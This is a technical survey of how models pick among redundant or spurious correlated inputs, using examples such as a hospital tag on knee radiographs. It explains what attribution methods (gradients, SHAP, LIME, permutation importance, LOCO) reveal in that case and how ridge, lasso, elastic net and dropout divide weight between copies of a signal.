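# Which of several correlated inputs a model uses, and what feature attribution says about it

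## Redundant inputs, spurious inputs and attribution scores

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Each method scores every input by how much it contributed, either to one prediction (local attribution) or to the model's predictions overall (global attribution). The scores become hard to interpret when several inputs carry the same information about the label, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. A model can then do equally well with any one of these inputs or a mixture of them.

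*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer with a neural network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs and is about to be used at a hospital. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. Such a tag could predict the label if one hospital in the training data tags its films and sees most of the arthritis cases. A model trained on those data could get most of the training labels right using either the joint or the tag, and it would also do well on new films from the same hospitals. At a hospital that tags all of its films or none of them, only the joint would help the model detect arthritis. Classifiers of real chest and hip radiographs have similarly picked up traces of the hospital or the scanner.

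### Kinds of input

Inputs are redundant when they carry the same information about the label, and they are copies when they are exactly equal. The core input is the one whose link to the label should hold wherever people use the model. In the example, this is the state of the joint. A spurious input, such as the tag, predicts the label in the training data through a link that need not hold elsewhere. A spurious input that the model relies on is called a shortcut.

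Training data doesn't show which inputs are spurious. Adebayo and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the domain. The strength of an input's association with the label is a poor substitute for their judgement. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that several groups of features were mainly spurious even though they had high mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another) with the label.

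*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes one in which the spurious part of the input carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries no such information during deployment. This definition excludes exact copies of the core input, which never add information to it. The looser definition, a link that need not hold elsewhere, includes copies, and the model's choice between inputs is most open when they are copies.

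A proxy is an input that stands in for another variable, such as a protected attribute or the label itself. The tag is a proxy for the hospital. Proxies matter most when somebody has deliberately left the other variable out. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a linear model can still depend implicitly on an excluded sensitive input through inputs correlated with it.

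A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the label on its own but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the example $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is noise. The suppressor is $x_2$, since subtracting it from $x_1$ recovers $s$ exactly.

### Two copies of one signal

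The smallest version of the problem has two inputs and no noise. Let $s$ be a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, let the label be $y = s$, and let both inputs equal the signal, $x_1 = x_2 = s$. Think of $x_1$ as the joint and $x_2$ as the tag. A linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then outputs $(w_1 + w_2)s$, and its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - f(x))^2 = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2.$$

The error is zero whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2) all fit the data perfectly. Statisticians call such inputs perfectly collinear, and the least-squares equations have infinitely many solutions. More data of the same kind does not help, because every new example has $x_1 = x_2$ and repeats the same constraint on the sum. Which solution the model ends up with depends on something other than fit, such as a penalty on the weights or the path that training takes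 from its starting point.

Exact copies are uncommon in practice, but a near-copy leaves almost as much freedom in how a model splits its weights. Suppose the second input has added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Among models whose weights sum to 1, the error is now $w_2^2\sigma^2$, so the best model puts all its weight on $x_1$, and enough data would identify it. But with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a model that puts all its weight on the noisy copy has an error of only 0.01, or 1% of the label's variance, and an even mixture has an error of 0.0025. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define a Rashomon set as all models of a given class whose expected loss exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a chosen $\epsilon$. If the reference is the best model and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the set contains every split from pure $x_1$ to pure $x_2$, so two analysts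 with the same data could reach nearly the same accuracy with models that rely on different inputs.

### The attribution methods

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the example whose prediction is being explained, and $x_i$ is one of its $d$ inputs. Some methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input vector that represents the absence of information, such as all zeros or the average example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the local methods into one notation, which the formulas below follow closely.

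The gradient score for an input is the slope of the output with respect to that input, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. For a linear model, this is the weight $w_i$. For other models, it can be close to zero even for an input that matters a good deal, if the function is flat around $x$.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the input's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. For a linear model without an intercept, the scores add up to the output. An input whose value is zero always scores zero, so the scores depend on how the variables are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show this in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with two equivalent linear models and an all-zeros baseline. Being male contributes 0 when male is coded as 0 and −10 when it is coded as 1.

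Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the example, and multiplies the average by the input's distance from its baseline value. Write $p(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$ for the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ for the slope in input $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, but how that total is split among the inputs depends on the baseline $x'$. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey get scores of (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

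LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many perturbed versions of the example and fits a simple model $g$, usually a sparse linear one, to the outputs of $f$ on them. It minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(P_z(x)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $z$ records which inputs keep their values, $P_z(x)$ is the perturbed example, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

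Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. For each employee one takes the rise in profit when that employee joins a group of colleagues, and averages the rise over all groups with suitable weights. With inputs as the employees and $v(S)$ as the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

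SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known application of the idea to models. A model usually cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst fills them in and averages the results. For marginal Shapley values, the analyst draws the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})$. For conditional Shapley values, the analyst draws them from their distribution given the known ones, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S)$. The two kinds of Shapley value are equal when the inputs are independent but generally differ when the inputs are correlated.

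Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) are global, and both work with the model's error $L$. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, give them as

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(y, f(\tilde x_j, x_{-j})\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr),$$

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(y, f_{-j}(x_{-j})\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr).$$

To compute permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the values of input $j$ across examples, which gives $\tilde x_j$, without retraining the model. For LOCO, the analyst deletes the input, trains a new model $f_{-j}$ on the remaining ones, and compares it with the original model. Permutation importance takes little compute because it needs only new predictions, while LOCO needs a new training run for every input.

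### Three questions behind one score

People use attribution scores to answer at least three questions, and the answers can differ completely when inputs are redundant.

One question is how much this fitted model relies on an input, meaning how far the output changes when someone changes that input and holds the others fixed. An applicant whom a bank's model has refused a loan needs this answer. Chen and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, call an attribution that serves such a person "true to the model". Even here, the phrase "the model uses this input" is ambiguous. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a model that adds two inputs, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and a suppressor $x_2$ that is independent of the label. The sum is exactly $y$, so the output has no statistical relation to $x_2$ across the data. But changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, so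 the model relies on $x_2$ by the definition above, and it does so to cancel the $-x_2$ term in $x_1$.

Another question is which inputs carry information about the label, regardless of how any particular model uses them. This matters to a biologist looking for genes that predict the response to a leukaemia drug, and the 2020 paper calls the matching attribution "true to the data". *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) divides the question further. An input can be informative about the label on its own, or it can add information beyond what the other inputs provide, and neither implies the other. A noisy copy of a perfect predictor is informative on its own but adds nothing when the perfect predictor is also an input. If the label is 1 exactly when two independent fair coin flips differ, each flip alone carries no information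 about the label, but the two together predict it perfectly. The guide concludes that no single importance score can give insight into more than one of these types of association.

LOCO directly estimates how much accuracy would be lost if an input became unavailable and the model were refitted without it. A clinic deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test would want to know this. Fisher and colleagues call it algorithm reliance, as opposed to model reliance, and observe that it compares two models and so does not measure how much either one relies on the input. It is more closely related to whether the input adds information about the label. Ewald and colleagues prove that if both fits are optimal for squared error, a non-zero LOCO score means that the input carries information about the label beyond what the other inputs provide. Real fits on finite data are rarely optimal, so in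 practice a non-zero score does not guarantee this.

These questions have different answers in the two-copy example. The model may rely on $x_1$ entirely, partly or not at all, depending on $w_1$. Each input alone carries all the information about the label, but adds none once the other is known. Removing either input and refitting the model does not make its predictions worse. A high score for $x_1$ would therefore correctly describe the information it carries, but could be quite wrong about how much the model uses it. A score of zero could be correct about the effect of removing $x_1$ and refitting, even if the current model relies entirely on $x_1$.

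Other authors draw similar distinctions. Burk and colleagues distinguish an input's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm across the models it would produce from fresh samples, and to the process that generated the data. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) sorts methods by how much credit they give an input for information it shares with other inputs. Methods for scientific inference give full credit, methods for selecting features give none, and permutation importance falls in between. *Feature Importance* (2023) treats causal importance separately because it concerns what would happen if something in the world changed; removing the tag from the film, for example, would not cure a patient's arthritis.

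### Why the inputs have to disagree

Test accuracy does not show which of several correlated inputs a model relies on if the test set has the same correlations as the training data. With two copies of an input, all models with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ give the same output whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so no test set of such examples can distinguish them, however large it is. Nor can any attribution score that depends only on the outputs for such examples.

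When the two inputs differ, with $x_1 = a$ and $x_2 = b$, the output is $b + w_1(a - b)$. At $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the weights (1, 0) give 1, the weights (0, 1) give −1, the even mixture gives 0, and (3, −2) gives 5. If the model is linear and its weights sum to 1, one such example is enough to find $w_1$. A neural network may behave differently from one example to the next, so testing it takes many examples.

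*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It did very well on new images with the same layout, which any of the three rules would explain. On images that broke the link between location and object, it did no better than random guessing, so it had learned to use location.

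Most real correlations are imperfect, so an ordinary test set already contains some examples in which the inputs disagree. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls these examples bias-conflicting and notes that, during training, they also discourage reliance on the spurious input. Average accuracy obscures performance on these examples. Suppose the tag agrees with the diagnosis on 980 of 1,000 test films. A model that uses only the tag scores 98% and gets all 20 conflicting films wrong, while a model that uses the joint might also score 98% but with its 20 mistakes scattered across the test set.

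When conflicting examples are scarce, an experimenter can make them. Adebayo and colleagues start with images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They add the tag and record how often the prediction switches to that class. They call this frequency the spurious score. They treat a model that scores above 0.85 as dependent on the tag, and one that scores below 0.1 for every signal they test as normal. The score counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses a tag that changes the model's confidence but not its prediction.

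Adding a tag to a film produces a realistic image, but no real patient has one height in centimetres and a different height in inches. The model's output for such a patient is an extrapolation that the training data never constrained. The output still shows what the fitted function does with each input, but this matters for predictions only if the two recorded heights can differ in practice, for example because of a typing error in one field.

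## Theory of penalised linear models

When two inputs are copies, least squares leaves the split of weight between them open, because any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly. A penalty on the size of the weights usually settles the split. The fitted model then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(y - f(x)\bigr)^2 + \lambda R(w),$$

where $R$ grows with the weights and the strength $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Analysts mostly choose a penalty for other reasons, such as preventing overfitting or keeping the number of inputs small, but their choice also determines how the model divides weight between redundant inputs.

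### Two copies

Ridge uses $R = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. With $x_1 = x_2 = s$ and $y = s$, the quantity to minimise is

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives $\lambda w_1 = 1 - w_1 - w_2$ and $\lambda w_2 = 1 - w_1 - w_2$. The right-hand sides are the same, so both weights are $1/(2 + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, each copy gets a weight of 0.476, for a total of 0.952. A model with only one copy would give it a weight of $1/(1 + \lambda)$, or 0.909, so recording a signal twice weakens the penalty on it. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) derives the equal weights for any set of identical inputs. It also says that they add up to the weight of a single input, but this is not true at equal penalty strength. For two copies, it is true if the single input has half the penalty strength.

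Lasso uses $R = |w_1| + |w_2|$. When neither weight is negative, both the error and the penalty depend only on the total $W = w_1 + w_2$, and $(1 - W)^2 + \lambda W$ is smallest at $W = 1 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is 0.95, and (0.95, 0), (0, 0.95) and (0.475, 0.475) are equally good solutions. Weights of opposite sign have a larger penalty for the same total, so lasso excludes solutions like (3, −2). Tibshirani (2012) proves more generally, in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, that all lasso solutions at a given $\lambda$ make the same predictions on the training data and have the same sum of absolute weights, and that no two of them give an input opposite signs. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability 1. Ties therefore arise mainly with discrete inputs, such as yes/no fields, and with columns computed from other columns.

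When there is a tie, the split depends on the software. The popular R package glmnet uses cyclic coordinate descent, which *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* describes as optimising one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. If all weights start at zero, the first copy in the data file gets the full 0.95. Adding weight to the second copy would then raise the penalty by at least as much as it reduced the error, so that copy's weight stays at zero. Least angle regression (LARS) traces the solutions from the strongest penalty down to none. Tibshirani extends LARS to cover ties and proves that it returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is 0.475 on each copy. In an example with 5 observations and 10 inputs, two algorithms solved the same lasso problem, and one gave the fourth input a weight of 0.497 while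 the other gave it zero. Someone who assumed that a zero weight means an input is irrelevant would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two runs.

The elastic net adds the two penalties, with a strength $\lambda_1$ for the absolute weights and $\lambda_2$ for the squared ones. The absolute part doesn't depend on how the weight is split between the copies, so even a tiny squared part makes the split equal. Each copy gets $(2 - \lambda_1)/(4 + 2\lambda_2)$, which is again 0.476 if both strengths are 0.05. Zou and Hastie (2005) designed the method in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* with gene-expression data in mind. Genes in one biological pathway can be highly correlated, and a biologist would want the model to include the whole group if it includes one of them.

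Zou and Hastie call the tendency of highly correlated inputs to get nearly equal weights the grouping effect. They prove that every strictly convex penalty gives identical inputs equal weights. Suppose the penalty doesn't change when the weights on two identical inputs are swapped. If a solution gives them unequal weights, swapping those weights changes neither the fit nor the penalty. Averaging the original and swapped solutions also leaves the fit unchanged, but strict convexity makes the penalty smaller, so the unequal weights were not optimal. The lasso penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and the averaged solution has the same penalty as the original.

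Lasso and ridge belong to a family of penalties $|w_1|^q + |w_2|^q$. For a given total weight, the penalty for an even split is $2^{1-q}$ times the penalty for putting everything on one copy. This factor is ½ for ridge ($q = 2$) and 1 for lasso ($q = 1$). Exponents between 1 and 2 also favour an even split and, as the review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes, do not produce sparse models. Exponents below 1 favour putting all the weight on one copy. With $q = ½$, the factor is 1.41, and at a penalty strength of 0.1 the best model has a weight of 0.975 on one copy and 0 on the other. Both copies work equally well, and which one the model uses depends on where the optimisation starts. Depth in some neural networks implies a similar penalty.

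### The scale of an input

Now suppose the second input is $x_2 = 1.1s$. It carries the same information as before, but a given weight on it has 10% more effect on the prediction. For ridge, the two conditions become $\lambda w_1 = r$ and $\lambda w_2 = 1.1r$, where $r = 1 - w_1 - 1.1w_2$ is the part of the signal the model leaves unexplained. So $w_2$ is 1.1 times $w_1$, and $x_2$ supplies $1.1^2 = 1.21$ times as much of the prediction as $x_1$. The shares are about 45% for $x_1$ and 55% for $x_2$, whatever the strength of the penalty.

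Lasso is much more sensitive to the difference in scale. Producing one unit of the prediction adds $\lambda$ to the penalty through $x_1$ but only $\lambda/1.1$ through $x_2$, so lasso puts all of the weight on $x_2$, and it would do so however small the difference in scale.

Units of measurement can easily produce differences larger than 10%. If a table has the same heights in inches and in centimetres, the numbers in the centimetre column are 2.54 times as large. Without rescaling, ridge would draw 87% of the prediction from the centimetre column, and lasso would draw all of it. Analysts therefore usually standardise the inputs first, subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes the two columns identical.

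Standardising is one of several ways to scale inputs, and the choice can change which inputs a model uses. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted lasso to four real datasets, once after standardising and once after dividing each input by its largest absolute value, with the penalty strength set by cross-validation. On the triazines dataset, the five inputs with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of zero under the other scaling.

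Their theory concerns yes/no inputs, which have no obvious convention for rescaling. Such an input has a variance of $q(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the share of its values that are ones, so a rare property has a small variance. Their formulas imply that lasso without rescaling takes 5.3 times as much off the weight of an input present in 5% of examples as off one present in half of them. Standardising lowers that ratio to 2.3. Dividing each input by its variance removes the difference but makes the estimates noisier; for ridge, dividing by the standard deviation is enough. The proofs assume uncorrelated inputs and so don't directly cover copies, but the same effect would apply to a tag that hospitals put on only a few films.

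### Dropout on the inputs

Dropout is a training method for neural networks that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. It can also be applied to the inputs of a linear model, where it turns out to be ridge in another form. At each step, every input is independently multiplied by a random factor $m_j$, which is 0 with probability $\delta$ and $1/(1 - \delta)$ otherwise. The factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of $\delta/(1 - \delta)$. Averaging the squared error over these factors gives

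$$\mathbb{E}_m\Bigl(y - \sum_j m_j w_j x_j\Bigr)^2 = \bigl(y - f(x)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because the factors are independent, leaving the ordinary error plus a penalty on the squared weights. With standardised inputs, this is exactly ridge with a strength of $\delta/(1 - \delta)$. Dropping each input one time in eleven corresponds to a strength of 0.1 and gives each copy a weight of 0.476. Dropout favours splitting the weight because a model with all its weight on one copy loses its whole prediction whenever dropout removes that copy, whereas a model that uses both usually loses only half.

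Dropout penalises $w_j x_j$, so the units of an input make no difference. With $x_2 = 1.1s$, dropout still draws half of the prediction from each input. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) therefore describes dropout in linear regression as ridge on normalised inputs. The paper contrasts this with adding noise of a fixed variance to every input, which amounts to plain ridge and so depends on units.

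Dropout matches ridge only on average over the random factors, while real training draws new factors at every step. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) cites a proof by Clara and colleagues that, at a fixed learning rate, dropout adds noise to the weights that never vanishes for many datasets. The match also fails for classification. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) shows that the dropout penalty can then stay bounded as the weights grow, and can even fall as a single weight increases. Wager and colleagues find that dropout in logistic regression favours inputs that are rare but highly informative when present. In their simulation, 50 such inputs, each active 4% of the time, were mixed with 1,000 useless ones. On test examples where at least some of the rare inputs were active,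 dropout reached 73% accuracy, against 66% for an L2 penalty. A tag that appears on few films but predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly would also be such an input, so dropout would make it easier for the model to learn the shortcut.

### Noisy copies

With exact copies, how the model divides its weight has no effect on accuracy. This changes when each input is a separate noisy measurement of the signal, $x_1 = s + e_1$ and $x_2 = s + e_2$, with independent noise of variance 0.2 in each. The mean squared error is then

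$$\mathbb{E}\,(s - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2 = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2),$$

which is the ridge objective for exact copies with a strength of 0.2. Noise in the inputs does the work of the penalty, and plain least squares now splits the weight evenly, at 0.455 each. The best model with one input has an error of 0.167, and the best model with both has an error of 0.091, because averaging two measurements cancels part of the noise. Sharing the weight is the right choice here on statistical grounds alone.

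Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give the general rule for combining such measurements. The best weight for each measurement is inversely proportional to its noise variance, and every additional measurement reduces the error, though by less each time. By their formula, a third measurement with the same noise would reduce the error to 0.0625.

With unlimited data, even lasso gives these two inputs equal weight (0.432 each at a penalty strength of 0.1). In a finite sample, one of them will by chance be slightly more correlated with the label, and this can determine which one lasso selects. Earlier papers had often remarked that lasso tends to select one input from a correlated group, and Faletto and Bien offer what they believe is the first proof. They consider a label that depends on a hidden signal and a weaker input $x_3$, where the model has two nearly noiseless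 measurements of the hidden signal. As the penalty weakens, lasso first selects one of the two measurements, each with probability close to one half, and then selects $x_3$ before the other measurement. The theorem is narrow because it requires the hidden signal to be only slightly stronger than $x_3$.

The result matters for stability selection, which judges an input's importance by how often lasso selects it across random subsamples. Lasso selects each measurement of the stronger signal in about half of the runs and $x_3$ in nearly all of them, so the weaker input ranks above both measurements of the stronger signal. In a simulation by Faletto and Bien with ten measurements of one strong signal and ten weaker inputs, lasso selected many of the weaker inputs more often than any of the ten measurements. To fix this, they count how often lasso selects at least one of the correlated measurements.

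The statistical case for sharing weight between the two measurements assumes that both keep tracking the signal. Suppose that the second stops tracking it after training but varies as much as before. The model that splits its weight evenly now has an error of 0.587, while a model that had used only $x_1$ would still have an error of 0.167.

### A spurious input next to the core one

Now let the core input determine the label exactly, $y = x_1$, and let $x_2$ be a spurious input that has variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ with $x_1$. Least squares without a penalty gives the weights (1, 0). Ridge gives

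$$w_1 = \frac{1 + \lambda - \rho^2}{(1 + \lambda)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\rho\lambda}{(1 + \lambda)^2 - \rho^2},$$

which at a strength of 0.1 comes to 0.725 and 0.225. So the penalty alone has made the model rely on an input that it did not need.

The reason becomes clearer from the sum and the difference of the weights:

$$w_1 + w_2 = \frac{1 + \rho}{1 + \rho + \lambda}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{1 - \rho}{1 - \rho + \lambda}.$$

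Without a penalty, the sum and the difference of the two weights both equal 1. The two inputs mostly rise and fall together, so an error in the sum would affect the predictions a lot, and a weak penalty only lowers the sum to 0.95. The inputs seldom differ by much, so an error in the difference has little effect on the predictions, and the same penalty lowers the difference to 0.5. Ridge shifts substantial weight to the spurious input once $\lambda$ is comparable to $1 - \rho$. With the same penalty and a correlation of 0.99, the weights would be 0.522 and 0.431, with the smaller one on the spurious input.

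Zou and Hastie prove a more general bound on the gap between weights for the elastic net. If two standardised inputs have weights of the same sign, the gap, relative to the size of the label, is at most $\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}/\lambda_2$. This confirms that the weights converge as the correlation $\rho$ approaches 1, but the bound is very loose. In this example, it allows a gap of 4.5 or more, while the actual gap is 0.5.

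A stronger penalty does not always mean more weight on the spurious input, because eventually it shrinks everything:

| Ridge strength | Weight on core input | Weight on spurious input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 0.44 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The weight on $x_2$ peaks at $\lambda = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, or about 0.44. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model's error is only 0.015 on data like the training data, but it rises to 0.126 if $x_2$ becomes independent of $x_1$.

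Lasso at the same strength gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.95 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0, with an error of 0.0025 in both situations. As the penalty weakens, $x_1$ enters the model first because its covariance with the label is 1, while that of $x_2$ is 0.9. The unexplained part of the label is then a multiple of $x_1$. Its covariance with $x_2$ is always 0.9 times its covariance with $x_1$, so $x_2$ never reaches the threshold for entering.

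This protection depends on scale. If $x_2$ is multiplied by 1.2, its covariance with the label rises to 1.08, and it enters first. Between penalty strengths of 2.16 and 1.52, the spurious input is the only one in the model, even though the core input predicts the label perfectly. As the penalty weakens further, the core input enters and comes to have the larger weight. At a strength of 0.1, the weights are 0.934 on the core input and 0.015 on the spurious one. Any factor above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, reverses the order of entry.

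### Many inputs and limited data

The two-input calculation assumes unlimited data and no noise in the labels. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ridge without these assumptions. Their inputs consist of a core part $x_c$ and a spurious part $x_s$, each with $d$ components, such as the pixels of a boat and the pixels of the sea behind it. The label is a linear function of the core part plus independent noise. They measure how much the model has learned of the spurious correlation by

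$$C = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(\tilde x_c, x_s),\, y\bigr),$$

where $\tilde x_c$ is a core part drawn independently of everything else. In the example, one would replace the boat with a randomly chosen object, keep the blue background, and check whether the output still varies with the original label. If it does, only the background can be responsible. In the two-input example above, $C$ is 0.9 times the weight on $x_2$, or about 0.20 at a strength of 0.1.

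A model that ignores the spurious part has $C = 0$, but a model can also have $C = 0 $ while using it. In a linear model, a suppressor that has no covariance with the label adds nothing to $C$, however large its weight. If the output and the label both have mean 0 and variance 1, $C$ gives a lower bound on the expected squared error on new data where the core and spurious parts are independent. The bound is $2 - 2\sqrt{1 - C^2}$, which is 0.4 for $C = 0.6$.

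**No penalty.** When the least-squares solution is unique, $C$ is zero on average over the label noise, because the fitted weights equal the true ones plus an error that comes only from this noise, and the true weights on the spurious part are zero. For Gaussian data, uniqueness requires at least as many examples as inputs. If the number of Gaussian examples grows faster than $d$, $C$ is also close to zero in almost every individual sample, at most of order $\log d/\sqrt d$. This requires the model to have access to the whole core part without measurement error. In the example with noisy copies, least squares used both inputs without any penalty, and would have done so even if one had been spurious.

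**With a penalty.** For Gaussian data and a number of examples $n$ proportional to $d$, Bombari and Mondelli prove that $C$ is close to

$$\theta^\top \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P_s\, \Sigma\,\theta, \qquad\text{where}\qquad 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\bigl((\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ holds the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and $P_s$ keeps only the spurious components. The weights that ridge would produce from unlimited data with penalty strength $\tau$ are $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta$. The formula multiplies each weight on a spurious component by that component's covariance with the label and sums the products. Because $\tau$ is always larger than $\lambda$, limited data have the same effect on $C$ as a stronger penalty.

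**The covariance spectrum.** Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper limits on $C$. It cannot exceed the size of the covariance between the core and spurious parts, and it vanishes under a very strong penalty because all the weights do. The remaining limit is the informative one when the penalty is weak. It is proportional to

$$\tau\,\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss}) - \lambda_{\min}(S)}{\lambda_{\min}(S)},$$

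where $\Sigma_{ss}$ is the covariance of the spurious part, $S$ is its covariance once the core part is known, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. A small $\lambda_{\min}(S)$ means that the core part almost determines some combination of spurious components. With two inputs, $S$ is $1 - \rho^2 = 0.19$, and the limit comes to 0.43, about twice the actual value of $C$.

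A large $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss})$ means that the spurious components vary together along one direction, as the pixels of a uniformly blue background do. Bombari and Mondelli treat this as a measure of how simple the spurious pattern is. Ridge penalises such a pattern lightly because many small weights can add up to a large effect. In the two-input example, having ten copies of $x_2$ instead of one would raise their combined weight at a strength of 0.1 from 0.225 to 0.299.

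An upper limit can't show that $C$ rises with $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{ss})$, so the evidence for this comes from experiments. Bombari and Mondelli took 10,000 images of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and transformed the backgrounds to spread their variance more evenly over all directions. The more evenly they spread it, the lower $C$ became. The error on ordinary test images also rose, because the background had been helping the model recognise boats.

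**The best strength for test error.** Practitioners normally choose $\lambda$ to minimise the error on held-out data that resemble the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, this choice falls in a range where $C$ is positive and still rising with $\lambda$. The proof assumes that there are more examples than inputs, and that the core components are uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1. Raising $\lambda$ from zero then reduces the test error at first, because least squares is unstable when inputs are correlated. For example, with two inputs and a correlation of 0.9, label noise causes 5.3 times as much variance in each weight as it would with independent inputs. The penalty also moves weight to the spurious part, but this adds little error on data where the correlation persists. If there are enough examples per input, the test error starts to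 rise again before $C$ reaches its peak.

The number of examples the theorem requires depends on the data. For pairs of inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and label noise of variance 1, it requires over 4,000 examples per input. This condition is only sufficient, and the experiments show the same pattern with far fewer examples. In both synthetic Gaussian data and Color-MNIST (handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the digit), the test error fell while $C$ rose over a range of penalty strengths. Tuning a ridge penalty on held-out data from the same source therefore gives no protection against spurious inputs, and some of the improvement it finds comes with greater reliance on them.

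**Over-parameterised models.** Bombari and Mondelli also trained a two-layer neural network on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks. Here $C$ remained well above zero even with almost no penalty, unlike in linear regression. They explain the difference with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while ridge fits the second. If the number of hidden units $p$ grows sufficiently faster than $n$, with $n$ proportional to $d$, the predictions of this model approach those of linear ridge on the original inputs with a strength of

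$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda,$$

where $\mu_1$ measures the linear component of the activation function and $\tilde\mu^2$ the size of its non-linear remainder. The first term does not contain $\lambda$, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty even when nobody has added one. In effect, the non-linear remainder acts like independent noise in the hidden units, and noise of that kind is equivalent to ridge.

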